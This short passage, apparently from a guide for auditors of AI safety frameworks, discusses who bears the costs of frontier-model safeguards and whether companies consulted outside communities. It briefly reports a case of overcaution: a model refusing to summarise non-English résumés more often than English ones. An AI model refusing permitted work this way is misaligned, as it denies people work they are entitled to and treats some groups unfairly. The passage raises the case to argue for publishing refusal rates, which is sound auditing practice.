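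Next, the auditor should work out who bears the burden of these laws and safeguards. The laws on frontier models put most of the direct costs on large developers, but safeguards also burden the people they wrongly block. Cohere notes that a model can do harm by refusing to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones. A developer should therefore publish refusal rates for different groups of users as well as the number of attacks it stopped.

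Finally, the auditor should ask who was consulted. Silva and Oduro object that companies designed their frameworks internally, without consulting the communities that AI affects. NVIDIA lists stakeholder consultation among the sources for its general catalogue of hazards, but it based its list of frontier hazards on its own analysis and existing research. New York will let members of the public report suspected safety incidents, though an algorithm's refusal of a mortgage probably wouldn't count as one. Companies can easily consult people without changing anything, so the auditor should ask to see a threshold or safeguard that changed because of what somebody outside the company said.
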